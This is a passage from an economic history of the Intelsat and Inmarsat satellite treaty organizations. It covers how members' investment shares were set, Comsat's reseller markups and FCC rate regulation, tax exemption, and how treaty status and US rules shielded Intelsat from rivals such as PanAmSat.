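The simplest cause of a mismatch between use and investment share was delay. If a Signatory's traffic began to grow in March, just after a reset, its investment share did not normally catch up until the following March. Fast-growing users therefore tended to pay to use capital supplied by slower-growing ones. Intelsat did not refund the difference later, and had no strong reason to, since the other members' money had been in use in the meantime.

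The sums were small for Comsat, the largest member. Its share went from 21.9 percent in March 1992 to 21.8 percent in March 1993, then fell to 20.2 percent a year later. If a gap of 1.6 percentage points had lasted a full year, Comsat would have earned between $4 million and $5 million before tax on the capital that others were using. Small countries could have much larger gaps relative to their size, for instance when they opened their first earth station.

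The 40 percent cap on Board votes did not limit how much capital a Signatory had to supply, so a Signatory's share of the capital could also exceed its share of the votes.

A Signatory that used the satellites but did not want to invest more posed a harder problem. Its telephone business might be growing while its government rationed foreign currency, and Article 9 required contributions in dollars or a currency freely convertible into dollars. Under the original Article 6, such a Signatory could ask to avoid an increase in its share, but not to go below the share it already held. It had to take the increase unless other Signatories volunteered for the difference, and even then the arrangement lasted only until the next March.

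Under Article 21, a Signatory that withdrew was entitled to its percentage of Intelsat's value, but Intelsat could pay it over the same period in which the remaining members recovered their capital. The departing Signatory also had to pay its share of contracts that the Board had already authorized, unless the Board excused it.

The Signatories relaxed the rules in April 1995, when they approved two changes to Article 6. The consolidated text in the Government of Colombia's *Decreto 1472 de 2002* (2002) dates these changes to September and October 1996. A Signatory could now request any smaller share down to the minimum, as long as others took up the difference. No Signatory could hold more than 150 percent of its share of use. A member with 10 percent of the traffic could therefore hold from 0.05 to 15 percent of the capital, if other members agreed to hold correspondingly more or less.

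This departed considerably from the original design. If the member with half the use in the worked example had reduced its investment to 30 percent, it would pay 220 and get back 72, so its net cost would be 148 instead of 100. It would also have fewer votes on the charges it paid. A higher return would benefit members that had invested more than their use required and hurt this member, creating the ordinary conflict between owners and customers. The 150 percent limit restricted that conflict on the owners' side, but there was no similar limit on how little a heavy user could invest.

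In April 1996 the Signatories approved further amendments that would let them change the 0.05 percent minimum and let the Board accept investment from other entities that a Signatory or government designated. Cyprus's 1998 law includes these amendments, but the text Colombia published in 2002 does not, so it is unclear whether they took effect.

### How Inmarsat measured use

Inmarsat also had to decide which country to credit for a call to or from a ship. Article V of its Operating Agreement split the use equally between the Signatory of the country under whose authority the ship operated and the Signatory of the country on land where the call began or ended. If a Greek ship called an office in New York, Greece's Signatory and Comsat would each receive half the credit, whichever country's earth station handled the call.

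Under this rule, Signatories from countries with large shipping registers but few callers on land would have had to invest heavily because of ships whose owners and customers lived elsewhere. If a Signatory's ship traffic was more than twenty times its land traffic, it could therefore ask Inmarsat to count its total use as only twice its land traffic, or to give it a share of 0.1 percent if that was higher. A Signatory with 63 units of ship traffic and 3 of land traffic could reduce its measured use from 66 units to 6.

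Inmarsat also adjusted shares more slowly. It measured use over a full year instead of six months, and a reset could not cut a share by more than half. Increases had a similar limit, so a Signatory that started with 4 percent could hold at most 6 percent after the first reset, even if it accounted for 10 percent of use. The Council offered the unallocated capital to Signatories that wanted more and spread any remainder across the membership. Members could plan their spending more easily, but one whose use grew quickly could remain underinvested for years.

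These adjustments could accommodate members that wanted a slightly smaller part in the same business, but they were less useful when members disagreed about what business to be in. In the 1990s, for example, some Signatories refused to pay their required percentage of a new Inmarsat system (Sagar, 1998, *The Privatization of Inmarsat*).

### From the satellite to the customer

Intelsat sold telephone capacity in *half-circuits*, each a two-way link between one earth station and a satellite. This made it easy to divide use between countries. Under Article 15, only a Signatory could apply for capacity in a member country's territory, so a broadcaster or telephone company that wanted a satellite link had to go through its national Signatory.

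Intelsat's Board set the wholesale price. The rate for a given service was the same worldwide but could vary with the amount bought and the length of the contract, so large and permanent customers generally paid less, according to GAO. In many countries the Signatory that set the retail price was also the telecommunications regulator, so no independent body oversaw what it charged customers.

The United States had one more layer of sellers than most countries, because Comsat sold mainly to telephone companies, the largest of which were AT&T, MCI and Sprint. The FCC regulated Comsat's prices and its rate of return on its investment in the two organizations. In 1991 Intelsat charged $390 a month for a voice circuit that Comsat sold for $610, according to figures from Alpha Lyracom (1991), a rival satellite company. Comsat gave large discounts for long commitments, and by the end of 1993 more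 than 95 percent of eligible voice half-circuits were under such contracts. Its three largest customers could also use undersea cables, which they partly owned.

The FCC introduced competition in earth stations long before it did in satellite capacity. From 1966 Comsat had to own half of every US earth station that served Intelsat. In 1984 the FCC ended that rule and made Comsat charge separately for its earth stations and satellite capacity, so that other companies could compete to run the stations. Those companies still had to buy satellite capacity from Comsat.

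By 1996 more than 70 countries allowed some customers to buy directly from Intelsat, though some limited this to companies the government had chosen. The United States allowed it only in 1999. US customers could then buy at the same rates as a Signatory, plus a 5.58 percent surcharge that went to Comsat. They used the satellites without investing in them, and Comsat remained the US investor.

The right to buy directly did not guarantee that capacity was available. The FCC's *Availability of INTELSAT Space Segment Capacity to Users and Service Providers* (2000) reported that Comsat had bought or reserved 59 percent of the capacity that could serve the United States, while direct customers had 4 percent. Another 25 percent was uncommitted, but in small pieces across thirteen satellites. Comsat replied that it was using nearly all of its capacity and that new satellites would relieve the shortage.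 The FCC concluded that direct customers did not have enough opportunity to buy, whatever Comsat's intentions, and ordered both sides to negotiate.

Inmarsat's services reached customers through the owners of *land earth stations*, which connected its satellites to the telephone network. Comsat had stations in Connecticut, California and Turkey, one for each main ocean region. It bought satellite capacity from Inmarsat and sold complete calls and messages to shipping lines, cruise ships, fishing fleets, oil companies and the US Navy. Some sales went through another reseller. For example, Comsat sold data links to Aeronautical Radio, an airline-owned company that used them to provide cockpit communications.

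Few operators had stations everywhere, so they also bought from each other. Comsat served its airline customers over the Indian Ocean through a station owned by KDD, the Japanese Signatory, and in return Comsat could carry calls for KDD's customers over the Atlantic. Like Intelsat, Inmarsat set the wholesale charge, and the company that dealt with the customer set the retail price, subject to its national regulator. The Inmarsat company continued to use earth station operators as its retailers. Its standard agreement with them, published by Law Insider, gives an operator a non-exclusive right to buy satellite service from the company and sell its own services through named stations.

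## How profitable were they, and who kept the money?

Intelsat was very profitable by the end of its time as a treaty organization. In 2000, its last full year, it had net income of $504 million on revenue of $1.1 billion, a margin of about 46 percent, according to its privatization announcement, published by SpaceNews. That money belonged to the Signatories as investors. Many of them also profited by reselling satellite capacity at home for more than they had paid Intelsat. Comsat's markup on some services in the United States was larger than the price Intelsat charged.

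### Intelsat's results from 1974 to 2000

*Intelsat posts 29th consecutive year of profitability*, a news report on the results for 2002, implies that Intelsat made a profit every year from 1974 to 2002. It may have made money earlier too, since 1974 was only the first full year under the permanent agreement.

Comsat paid its first dividend in 1970, according to a Comsat chronology, but the satellites may not have been profitable yet. Comsat had raised $200 million from shareholders and soon found that Intelsat needed less, according to the federal appeals court in Washington in *Communications Satellite Corp. v. F. C. C.* (1977). Some of Comsat's early income probably came from interest on the unspent money.

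A long run of profits is also less impressive for Intelsat than for an ordinary company. Intelsat's charges had to include a return for members, so its Board planned for a profit every year. At the target return of 16 to 18 percent, members' capital at the end of 1993 would have earned $270 million to $304 million a year.

The Board changed the target from time to time. The FCC's *Direct Access to the INTELSAT System* (1998), a notice on whether to let US customers buy directly from Intelsat, put it at up to 21 percent. The FCC's decision, *Direct Access to the INTELSAT System* (1999), put it at between 14 and 18 percent.

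| Year | Revenue | Net income | Target return before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | – | $270 million to $304 million, if Intelsat met its target | 16 to 18% |
| 1998 | – | – | Up to 21% |
| 1999 | – | – | 14 to 18% |
| 2000 | $1.1 billion | $504 million | – |
| 2002 (the Intelsat company) | $992 million | $274 million | – |

These targets were well above the interest rates Intelsat paid to borrow. It sold $200 million of notes at 6.625 percent in March 1994 and another $200 million at 8.375 percent that October, according to Comsat's *Form 10-K/A* (1995), an amended annual filing. Owners should earn more than lenders because they take more risk, and Intelsat's Signatories were liable for more than they had invested. Still, a target of about twice the interest rate on its debt looks generous for an organization that had been profitable for twenty years. Intelsat could borrow at low rates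 partly because of who owned it. GAO thought lenders would probably favor both satellite organizations because most of their Signatories had ties to governments.

Intelsat passed the borrowed money on to its members, which let them replace some of their own capital with cheaper debt. In 1993, for example, Comsat used its share of an Intelsat bond issue at 6.75 percent to pay off $30 million of its own notes at 9.55 percent.

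The 2001 announcement also gave Intelsat's EBITDA margin (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, as a share of revenue) as 86 percent. This overstates how profitable the business was because it leaves out the cost of the satellites, which Comsat's accounts assumed would last 10 to 13 years. In 2001 the Intelsat company was starting a $3 billion launch campaign, equal to more than three years of EBITDA at the 2000 level.

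Intelsat's 46 percent net margin is less remarkable than it looks. A satellite operator needs a lot of capital for each dollar of sales, and Intelsat got most of that capital from its members. It counted the return it paid them as profit, while a company that had borrowed the same sum would have recorded the interest as a cost. A 17 percent return on $3 billion of capital, for instance, is $510 million, close to what Intelsat earned in 2000.

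### Inmarsat's results

Inmarsat's profits are less well documented, and the evidence mostly concerns Comsat, its largest investor. In 1993 the FCC began an audit of Comsat's work as the US Signatory to Inmarsat and as a seller of mobile satellite services. According to Comsat, the FCC told it the next year that its earnings from those services did not appear excessive. The audit covered Comsat's retail sales as well as its investment, so it doesn't show what Inmarsat itself earned. It suggests, however, that Comsat was making money from the business about a decade after service began in 1982.

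Inmarsat could also raise money from outside its membership. It financed its second generation of satellites with a lease worth £140.4 million, and by the end of 1994 it had drawn £80 million of another £197 million for the third generation. The lenders presumably expected Inmarsat's charges to cover the payments, though they may also have counted on its Signatories.

### What tax exemption did to the accounts

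Intelsat's net income of $504 million was free of income tax. Every member state had agreed in the 1973 treaty to exempt Intelsat from national income tax, direct national taxes on its property and customs duties on its satellites. In Washington, Intelsat was also exempt from local taxes, except on property it did not use for its own purposes. It paid property tax on the part of its headquarters building occupied by tenants, according to GAO's *Historical Tax Treatment of INTELSAT and Current Tax Rules for Satellite Corporations* (2004).

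Under the treaty, any tax on Intelsat's income fell on its owners, the Signatories, rather than on Intelsat. The United States taxed Comsat, the US Signatory, on its share of that income, much as it would tax a partner in a partnership. The other Signatories were exempt from US tax on what they earned from Intelsat in the United States, so how much they paid depended on their own governments. GAO did not determine how much tax Intelsat or Comsat paid.

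This makes Intelsat's profit hard to compare with a private company's. In 1994 Comsat's income tax expense was 39 percent of its pre-tax income. Taxed at that rate, Intelsat's profit in 2000 would have been about $307 million, or 28 percent of revenue instead of 46 percent.

Because it was exempt from tax, Intelsat could also charge less than a taxed rival with the same costs, or charge the same prices and pay its members more. An ordinary company taxed at 39 percent would have to earn about 28 percent on its capital to give its owners a 17 percent return after tax, while Intelsat needed to earn only 17 percent.

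Comsat had to pay tax on its earnings from the satellites, but it earned investment tax credits on some of the costs of Intelsat and Inmarsat satellites. It used the credits to reduce its tax expense gradually over the satellites' working lives.

The Intelsat company's net income fell by 46 percent in the two years to 2002, but this does not show how much the exemption had been worth, because other changes also affected profit. Revenue fell by about 10 percent, and the company built a worldwide sales organization and a network of ground stations and fiber links. It also spent $34.4 million to end a contract.

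### What Signatories earned as investors

Comsat held about a fifth of Intelsat's capital in 1994. At the target return, its share would have earned between $55 million and $61 million before tax.

Much of the money went back into satellites. Comsat's operations generated $243 million in cash in 1994. The company spent $275 million on property and equipment and paid its shareholders $34 million in dividends, borrowing to help cover the difference. These totals cover the whole company, but most of its outstanding commitments to buy equipment were for Intelsat and Inmarsat satellites.

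Comsat also received about $50 million in cash from the other members between 1992 and 1994 as its share of Intelsat shrank, but this was payment for capital, not profit. In 1994 it received $13.5 million, half of what would be expected from the change in its share that March.

Comsat's overall profits are a poor guide to what it made from satellites, because it bought other businesses. In 1988 it reported a record net income of $61.9 million on revenue of $358.9 million. In 1994 it earned $77.6 million on revenue of $826.9 million, so its margin had fallen from 17 percent to 9 percent. By then it had merged with an antenna manufacturer and owned a film producer, most of a company that supplied video to hotels, and a stake in the Denver Nuggets basketball team.

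### What Signatories earned as resellers

In July 1996 GAO reported that Signatories receive a return on their investment and also "generally charge large markups" on Intelsat and Inmarsat services. GAO took the finding about markups from another analysis and gave no figures. It added that the markups might be evidence that the Signatories had benefited from the organizations' competitive advantages.

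In 1997, Comsat's published prices were between 1.26 and 3.7 times Intelsat's for the same kinds of link, according to *Sample Tariff Comparison for Major Services*.

| Type of link and contract | Intelsat, per month | Comsat, per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, 64 kilobits per second, 5 years | $295 | $1,000 | 3.39 |
| The same, 10 years, up to 270 circuits | $250 | $515 | 2.06 |
| The same, 15 years, more than 1,080 circuits | $240 | $330 | 1.38 |
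| Voice, 2.048 megabits per second, 5 years | $7,790 | $28,800 | 3.70 |
| Business data, 64 kilobits per second, 1 year | $370 | $465 | 1.26 |

The highest ratios were for voice customers on short contracts with Comsat. Signing for fifteen years instead of five cut Intelsat's price by 19 percent, but it cut Comsat's price by 52 percent for a small customer and 67 percent for one with more than 1,080 circuits. Since nearly all eligible voice circuits were under long-term contracts, the typical customer probably paid a markup nearer the lower end of the range. Part of the gap may also come from comparing Comsat's 1993 voice prices with Intelsat's 1997 prices.

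If Intelsat earned 46 percent on each sale, as it did overall in 2000, its $295 charge included roughly $135 of profit for all the Signatories. Comsat, the reseller, added $705 to the price of the same circuit. On the cheapest voice contract, Intelsat's $240 charge included about $110 of profit, and Comsat added $90. Comsat's markup also had to cover its own costs, so it was not all profit. But for a US customer on a short contract, Comsat's markup mattered far more than the return that Intelsat's Board had set.

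AT&T, MCI WorldCom and Sprint campaigned against these prices as the Satellite Users Coalition. In *Response to COMSAT Arguments Regarding Satellite Users Coalition Direct Access Submissions*, the coalition put the average markup on voice services at more than 100 percent. It also accused Comsat of using its short-term prices to push customers into long contracts. In 1995 Comsat raised the monthly price of one business link from $9,620 to $59,245 for customers without a long commitment. In 1997 it charged $10,305 a month for a similar link on a one-year contract.

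Comsat replied that its costs justified the markups and that Intelsat's return did not cover those costs. The coalition pointed out that Comsat had declined the FCC's invitation to supply detailed cost data, and had recently chosen to invest more in Intelsat because it expected "a strong return". The carriers stood to gain from lower prices, but Comsat could have settled the question by releasing its cost figures.

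The FCC estimated that buying directly from Intelsat would save customers 10 to 71 percent of Comsat's rates. The upper figure matches the five-year voice contract in the table. Direct customers still paid Comsat a 5.58 percent surcharge, meant to recover certain costs of acting as Signatory. That was much less than the smallest markup in the table, but Comsat had other costs as a reseller, such as marketing, that the surcharge may not have covered.

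### How US regulators limited Comsat's profit

The FCC limited Comsat's profit to a percentage of its *rate base*, the capital that the FCC accepted as serving customers. For example, if the limit were 12 percent and the rate base $500 million, Comsat could earn $60 million. Comsat could raise its permitted profit by investing more, but only if the FCC agreed to count the investment.

In February 1996, for example, a Chinese rocket carrying the Intelsat 708 satellite failed at launch. Comsat told investors that insurance fully covered the loss. It also said that the satellite's cost would stay out of its rate base, the investment on which it could charge customers a return, and that this might reduce its earning capacity.

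The FCC also limited Comsat's borrowing. The company could raise up to 45 percent of its total capital through long-term debt and hold up to $200 million in short-term debt.

The FCC took about ten years to impose these controls. Comsat filed its first prices in May 1965, and the FCC opened a case on them the next month. It postponed the hearings, resumed them in 1971 and stopped again in 1974 in the hope of a settlement. In 1975 it set a maximum return and ordered Comsat to lower its prices, but let the company keep everything it had already collected. Comsat went to court, and the D.C. Circuit suspended the price cut in 1976 while it considered the case. Customers kept paying the old prices, and the difference between the old and new prices was held in escrow for whichever side won.

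In 1984 the FCC considered letting US carriers buy directly from Intelsat and decided that callers would save little. It then relied on controlling Comsat's prices and rate of return for most of the next fifteen years.

By 1998 the FCC thought competition could largely replace limits on Comsat's return. It ended them for services that brought in about 85 percent of the company's Intelsat revenue, according to the FCC's *Commission Declares COMSAT Non-Dominant in Competitive Markets* (1998). It kept them for telephone and private-line service to 63 places where it found no effective competition, including Chad, Ethiopia and Nicaragua, and for occasional television transmissions to 142 places.

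Even there, the FCC wanted to replace the limit on returns with rules that would pass efficiency savings on to customers. A company that is allowed to earn a fixed percentage of its capital has little reason to use less capital. Comsat proposed a three-year cap on its prices instead, but the FCC rejected it.

The limits on Comsat's return did not guarantee that each price was close to cost. A company can stay within a limit on total profit and still charge a very high price for one service, if it earns less on others or has high costs. The coalition argued that an FCC ruling often cited in Comsat's defense had found only that the company offered all carriers the same rates and did not price below cost to drive out rivals.

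### Profit as evidence of market power

Economists usually test whether a seller faces real competition by comparing its prices with its costs. GAO wanted to do this in 1996 but found that price and cost data for satellite services were "not generally available or readily usable". Instead, it counted competitors and looked at how easily new ones could enter, and said it could not firmly conclude whether any particular market Intelsat served was competitive.

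Intelsat's profits don't show whether it was efficient. An efficient operator with new technology would have earned high returns, but so would an inefficient one that governments protected from rivals. Intelsat's owners also chose its target return and were its main customers, so its profit partly reflected what they had decided to charge themselves. In 1999 the FCC worried that Signatories might set Intelsat's prices too low. A foreign Signatory that could buy at those prices and sell in the United States would gain from the cheap capacity, while all the investors shared the cost. The FCC therefore barred a Signatory from buying capacity directly for traffic between the United States and its home market if it controlled at least half of the Intelsat capacity used in that market.

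Musey's *IGO Privatizations* put the revenue of the fixed-satellite industry at $7.2 billion in 2000, which makes Intelsat's share about 15 percent. Intelsat could still have had a monopoly on satellite telephone links to countries such as Chad, because the industry total includes satellites that broadcast television within a single region and could not be used for those calls.

Comsat's markups are better evidence of market power than Intelsat's profits, because a markup is the difference between two prices for the use of the same satellites. British customers could buy directly from Intelsat before US customers could, and BT, the British telephone company, told the US Senate that competition in Britain left no room for markups like Comsat's. BT had an interest in presenting its prices as competitive, but its account is consistent with the FCC's estimate of the savings from direct access.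 More than two years after the FCC opened direct access in the United States, WorldCom (2002) complained that it was still hard to get in practice and that wholesale prices remained inflated.

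## Did treaty status help or hinder the business?

Intelsat's profits could have come from good service, protection against rivals, or both. The treaty required would-be competitors to consult Intelsat, and most of Intelsat's owners helped decide who could sell satellite service in their countries. In exchange, Intelsat had to charge everyone the same price for the same service and reach every region. By the mid-1990s, private satellite companies were complaining that these arrangements kept them out of the market. Comsat disagreed, and GAO spent most of a year investigating for the Senate Commerce Committee.

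### The economic-harm test

The Assembly of Parties could only make recommendations about rival systems, but American regulators gave its recommendations much more force. As Keenan (1996), in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications v. Comsat Corp*, recounts, the FCC said in July 1985 that it would not issue a final license for a separate international system until the United States had finished consulting Intelsat about it. An American company therefore had to go through five steps:

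1. The FCC gave the company preliminary approval.
2. At least one foreign government agreed to let the system serve its territory.
3. The US government opened the consultation, and the company supplied information about its plans.
4. Intelsat's Board gave advice, and the Assembly of Parties issued findings on interference, on economic harm, and on whether the system would impede direct links between members through Intelsat.
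5. The FCC issued the final license.

PanAmSat, a company founded by Reynold Anselmo that also traded as Alpha Lyracom, received preliminary approval in September 1985 and final approval two years later. Its first satellite, launched in 1988, was the first commercial satellite outside Intelsat to carry international traffic.

The Assembly worried mainly about telephone calls. In 1992 it decided that rivals could offer any other service without harming Intelsat. According to Gleason, a US company that wanted to put more than 8,000 telephone-grade circuits on a satellite still had to show that it would not harm Intelsat, until the Assembly stopped considering economic harm in April 1997. Gleason traces the requirement to American interventions in the treaty talks of the 1960s and early 1970s. The US government had asked for this protection, presumably against European systems, and later had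 to negotiate relief from it for American companies.

GAO describes one failed consultation, which was officially about interference. Columbia Communications was leasing capacity on a NASA satellite over the Atlantic until Intelsat put its own satellite close by. When the NASA satellite's life was extended, Columbia asked to stay, and Intelsat found that the interference would be unacceptable. The FCC concluded that Intelsat had considered the position "too valuable from a commercial standpoint" to give up for another four years, and in May 1996 it let Columbia continue temporarily. Comsat denied that Intelsat had taken commercial value into account. If the FCC was right, ending the economic test removed less of Intelsat's protection from competitors than it seemed to, because Intelsat could still object to them on technical grounds.

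Rivals also objected to showing their business plans to a future competitor. Comsat replied that the filings contained no proprietary data and that it had to file similar information with the FCC. This evidence suggests that the test delayed rivals and made them reveal information about their plans, but rarely stopped them.

Inmarsat had a similar test for maritime services. Around 1994 its members resolved to presume that no other system would cause it economic harm. Competitors pointed out that the presumption did not guarantee them permission to operate if they began to hurt Inmarsat's business.

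### Owners that licensed their own competitors

A satellite can send signals to a country without its government's help, but a company needed *landing rights* to sell service there. It usually got them from the national telephone operator or with its help, and in most member countries that operator was Intelsat's Signatory. FCC data in GAO's report show that governments owned 83 percent of the Signatories and part of another 11 percent. In 71 percent of member countries, the Signatory was also the regulator that decided on licenses, radio frequencies and market access, and in another 14 percent the two were separate but related.

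Satellite companies told GAO that countries kept them out in four ways. Some countries authorized earth stations only if they served Intelsat, and some charged prohibitive fees for the smaller stations that private systems often used. Others refused to connect rivals to the telephone network or denied them radio frequencies.

A Signatory that admitted a rival risked its return on its investment in Intelsat, but for most Signatories that return was tiny, and they had more to lose as resellers of Intelsat's circuits. The economist Leonard Waverman, whose figures Gleason gave the Senate, estimated that in 1992 a telephone circuit cost Intelsat $1,000 a year to provide and that Intelsat charged Signatories $3,300 for it. The final customer paid $37,512 in the United States, where several carriers competed, and $73,428 in Europe.

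Comsat objected that GAO had not surveyed individual countries and that private systems had entered many of them. GAO admitted it had not had time for a survey, but replied that PanAmSat had sought access for more than ten years and still could not serve as many countries as Intelsat had members. Permission to carry television in a country also did not guarantee permission to carry telephone calls.

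This advantage did not really depend on the treaty. National telephone monopolies existed before Intelsat, and they would have had the same reason to favor a private satellite company if they had owned it.

### Orbital positions and capital

Only about 120 to 180 geostationary satellites can use the same frequency without interfering with each other, so good orbital positions are valuable. The first applicant to file with the ITU has the presumptive claim to a position, and governments file on behalf of companies. The United States, as Intelsat's host, had to forward Intelsat's applications promptly, and the FCC did so in one or two days. The FCC reviewed private companies' applications before forwarding them, and licensing took more than five years on average for the first two private international systems.

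That comparison overstates the gap, because the FCC sent a company's application to the ITU while licensing was still under way. Comsat blamed the FCC for the delays, since the FCC could file whenever it liked. That is a fair point about the cause, but Intelsat benefited from the delays whoever was to blame. In 1996 Intelsat held 31 orbital positions, had 24 satellites in orbit and was applying for 10 more positions.

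Intelsat could also raise money more cheaply. It could call on its members for capital, and in January 1993 it issued notes at 6.75 percent. Seven months later, PanAmSat paid 9.75 percent on $175 million of secured notes and 11.375 percent on a larger, riskier issue. The extra three percentage points on the secured notes cost PanAmSat about $5 million a year. Intelsat was also exempt from income tax, which its rivals had to pay.

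Government backing was probably not the only reason Intelsat borrowed at lower rates than PanAmSat, since Intelsat had a long record of profit and PanAmSat was a young company. EchoStar, which was planning a satellite television service for American homes, paid 12.875 percent to borrow in 1994. New satellite companies evidently paid high rates whether or not they competed with a treaty organization.

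### Protection from Washington

Some of Intelsat's strongest protection came from US rules. For many years the United States did not authorize any American satellite system outside Intelsat to carry commercial international traffic. In 1981 the FCC made an exception, allowing domestic satellites to carry some traffic between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

The FCC also made sure that Intelsat got a share of the traffic that cables could have carried. From 1971 a guideline required AT&T to keep a reasonable balance between cables and satellites on its transatlantic routes. Without it, AT&T had a reason to fill the cables first, because it partly owned them but had to rent satellite circuits from Comsat. About 82 percent of the half-circuits that Comsat rented from Intelsat in 1983 served the Atlantic region, according to the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*. The FCC dropped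 the guideline in 1988, partly because Intelsat no longer needed guaranteed traffic.

In 1983 several American companies applied to launch international satellite systems. The next year President Reagan determined that such systems were "required in the national interest", and the State and Commerce departments set the terms. The companies could sell capacity or lease it long-term, but could not connect to the public telephone network. They also had to find a foreign partner government and consult Intelsat. Congress endorsed these conditions in 1985.

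The 1984 decision opened the market to rivals but kept them out of its largest part, telephone service. An FCC official told GAO that this restriction was necessary to win approval from Intelsat, which was opposing competition. The government relaxed the restriction in stages and ended it in 1997. In the meantime, the new companies built their businesses around television and private corporate networks, and GAO thought this might have a lasting effect on them.

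PanAmSat expected Comsat to dominate telephone traffic even after 1997, because many customers had signed long contracts. It asked the FCC to let them leave those contracts without penalty. Comsat replied that its share of international telephone traffic had fallen from about 34 percent in 1987–88, when it negotiated the contracts, to about 25 percent. It added that customers could have chosen PanAmSat when they renegotiated in 1993–94. But the restrictions were still in force then, so PanAmSat could not have offered them full telephone service.

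### One price for busy and thin routes

Intelsat charged the same price for a circuit between New York and London as for one between Paris and Chad. A satellite over a quiet region costs about as much to build and launch as one over the North Atlantic, but it carries fewer calls and so earns less revenue to cover that cost. A uniform price can therefore make customers on busy routes pay part of the cost of serving quiet ones.

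Suppose that 900 circuits on busy routes cost Intelsat $1,000 each and 100 circuits on thin routes cost $3,000 each. The total cost is $1.2 million, so a uniform price has to be $1,200 per circuit to cover it. Customers on busy routes then pay $180,000 more than their circuits cost, which covers the $180,000 shortfall on thin routes.

A rival that serves only the busy routes can charge $1,100 and still make a profit. As Intelsat loses customers on those routes, it has to raise its uniform price, which drives away more of them.

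| Busy-route circuits Intelsat keeps | Thin-route circuits | Total cost | Uniform price needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | $1,200,000 | $1,200 |
| 450 | 100 | $750,000 | $1,364 |
| 100 | 100 | $400,000 | $2,000 |

The table assumes that Intelsat stops paying for the circuits it loses. That is optimistic, because it cannot return a satellite already in orbit. If its costs did not fall at all, losing half of the busy circuits would raise the price to about $2,180. Economists call this problem *cream-skimming*, and defenders of Intelsat's monopoly used it to argue against admitting rivals.

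Intelsat's discounts for large orders and long contracts gave it a partial defense against competitors. The discounts were worth most to carriers on busy routes, so an officially uniform price could be lower where competition was strongest.

It is unclear whether busy routes subsidized thin ones. Federal Trade Commissioner Varney, whom Gleason quotes, noted in 1995 that several studies, including one Intelsat had commissioned, had looked for the subsidy and failed to find it. The same year, the research organization RAND told Intelsat's members that little was known about subsidies between routes, but that competition would probably make averaged rates hard to keep.

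Varney also pointed out that PanAmSat had started with service between the United States and South America, when a company skimming the most profitable routes would have gone to the North Atlantic. Gleason thought the limits on telephone traffic had presumably influenced that choice. Gleason also argued that cables would already have skimmed the busy routes and exposed any subsidy. But the FCC's guideline had prevented AT&T from moving its transatlantic traffic freely until 1988, and Intelsat lost much of its share on cable routes afterward.

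The subsidy may have been small because routes shared satellites. A satellite over the Atlantic can serve West Africa as well as Europe, and Intelsat had plenty of spare capacity. The Cato Institute puts Intelsat's average circuit use at 49.7 percent for 1981 to 1983. Routes with little traffic may have paid less than their share of a satellite's total cost but more than it cost Intelsat to add them.

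### Serving every region

Intelsat's duty to reach everyone led it to build mostly multipurpose satellites. Comsat said this could reduce the quality of specialized services and put Intelsat at a disadvantage against systems designed for them. The Alliance for Competitive International Satellite Services, a coalition that included PanAmSat, Columbia and Motorola, replied that some of Intelsat's newer satellites focused on television.

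Comsat also said that public duties required Intelsat to keep capacity in reserve. In 1997 Intelsat was using only about 65 to 70 percent of its capacity and had six more satellites on order. Gleason suggests another reason for the surplus. Signatories with small investment shares could overestimate how much capital Intelsat needed, because Comsat and other large investors would pay for most of it.

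The coalition also disputed Comsat's complaint about slow decisions. It cited a press report that Intelsat expected to finish contracting for a television satellite over Asia in three months, rather than the usual six to twelve. That shows some flexibility in buying satellites, though not in changes that needed the Assembly's approval.

### What poorer members gained

The evidence that Intelsat connected poorer members to the rest of the world is stronger than the evidence that it gave their citizens cheap calls. Waverman counted 73 countries in 1997 that relied entirely on satellites for their links abroad, all of them developing countries and most of them in Africa. Their telephone operators could buy capacity at Intelsat's uniform wholesale rates.

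Few of the savings seem to have reached callers. The Signatories in those countries were all government monopolies, and many charged some of the world's highest prices for international calls. Ten minutes of occasional television transmission cost $236 in the United States, $1,000 in Pakistan and $1,700 in Indonesia, according to figures Comsat published in 1994. Waverman concluded that the monopolies kept the benefit of the low wholesale rates and that Intelsat, by adding to their profits, made them less willing to allow competition. Some of the money may still have served the public, since telephone revenue subsidized the post office in many countries.

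Many developing countries feared losing service without Intelsat. A US Treasury official told GAO that no private company had ever refused to serve a country, and that each country could choose whether to let private companies in. PanAmSat's early service to South America supports the first claim. But by 1996 PanAmSat had been operating for only eight years, and US rules had mostly kept it out of telephone service, which mattered most to these countries. In the 1970s they had no private alternative to Intelsat.

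### PanAmSat's case against Comsat

In July 1989 PanAmSat sued Comsat under the antitrust laws. According to *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation* (Newman, 1991), PanAmSat accused Comsat of joining a boycott of separate systems, delaying consultations, setting prices without regard to cost and buying more satellite capacity than it needed. PanAmSat also said that Comsat had told potential customers PanAmSat would not be ready in time.

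There was documentary evidence for the boycott claim. In April 1984, while the American applications were pending, the Meeting of Signatories voted unanimously not to sponsor separate systems. Comsat voted in favor, but at the State Department's direction it also presented a statement of US support for such systems. The Signatories reaffirmed the resolution in 1985 and 1986. Keenan attributes the resolution to fear that competing systems would destroy the Intelsat network and hurt less developed regions most.

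The courts never decided whether this was an illegal boycott. Under Intelsat's headquarters agreement with the United States, "representatives of the Parties" were immune from lawsuits over their official acts. Keenan, the trial judge, ruled in 1990 that the immunity covered Comsat when it acted as the US Signatory, and dismissed the case. Newman, writing for the appeals court, agreed, reasoning that Congress had created Comsat to take part in decisions about competing systems and could not have expected it to face antitrust liability for them. But Comsat had no immunity when it acted as a carrier selling satellite service to American customers, so the court let PanAmSat try again on that basis.

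PanAmSat then had to build a case without using the Signatories' actions inside Intelsat. The two sides exchanged more than 330,000 pages of documents and questioned over 35 current and former Comsat employees. But the court barred PanAmSat from questioning Intelsat's former Director General about the resolutions, and refused to let it add seventeen foreign telephone bodies and parent companies as defendants. In September 1996 Keenan ruled for Comsat on every claim without a trial. PanAmSat appealed to the Second Circuit, challenging the exclusion of the resolutions among other rulings, and lost in May 1997.

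According to GAO, the trial court found too little evidence that Comsat had broken antitrust law or set predatory prices. But the immunity had excluded the most direct evidence of joint action, so the outcome is better evidence of how strong that protection was than of how the Signatories behaved. Congress later removed Comsat's immunity as a Signatory. Under *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, Comsat was protected only when it followed specific written instructions from the US government.

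### Competition in 1996

How much competition Intelsat faced depended on the service.

| Market | Main competitors | US limits on rival satellites | Intelsat's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | Undersea cables | Strict | Strong only where cables were poor or absent |
| Television within a region | Many national, regional and private satellites | Few | One supplier among several |
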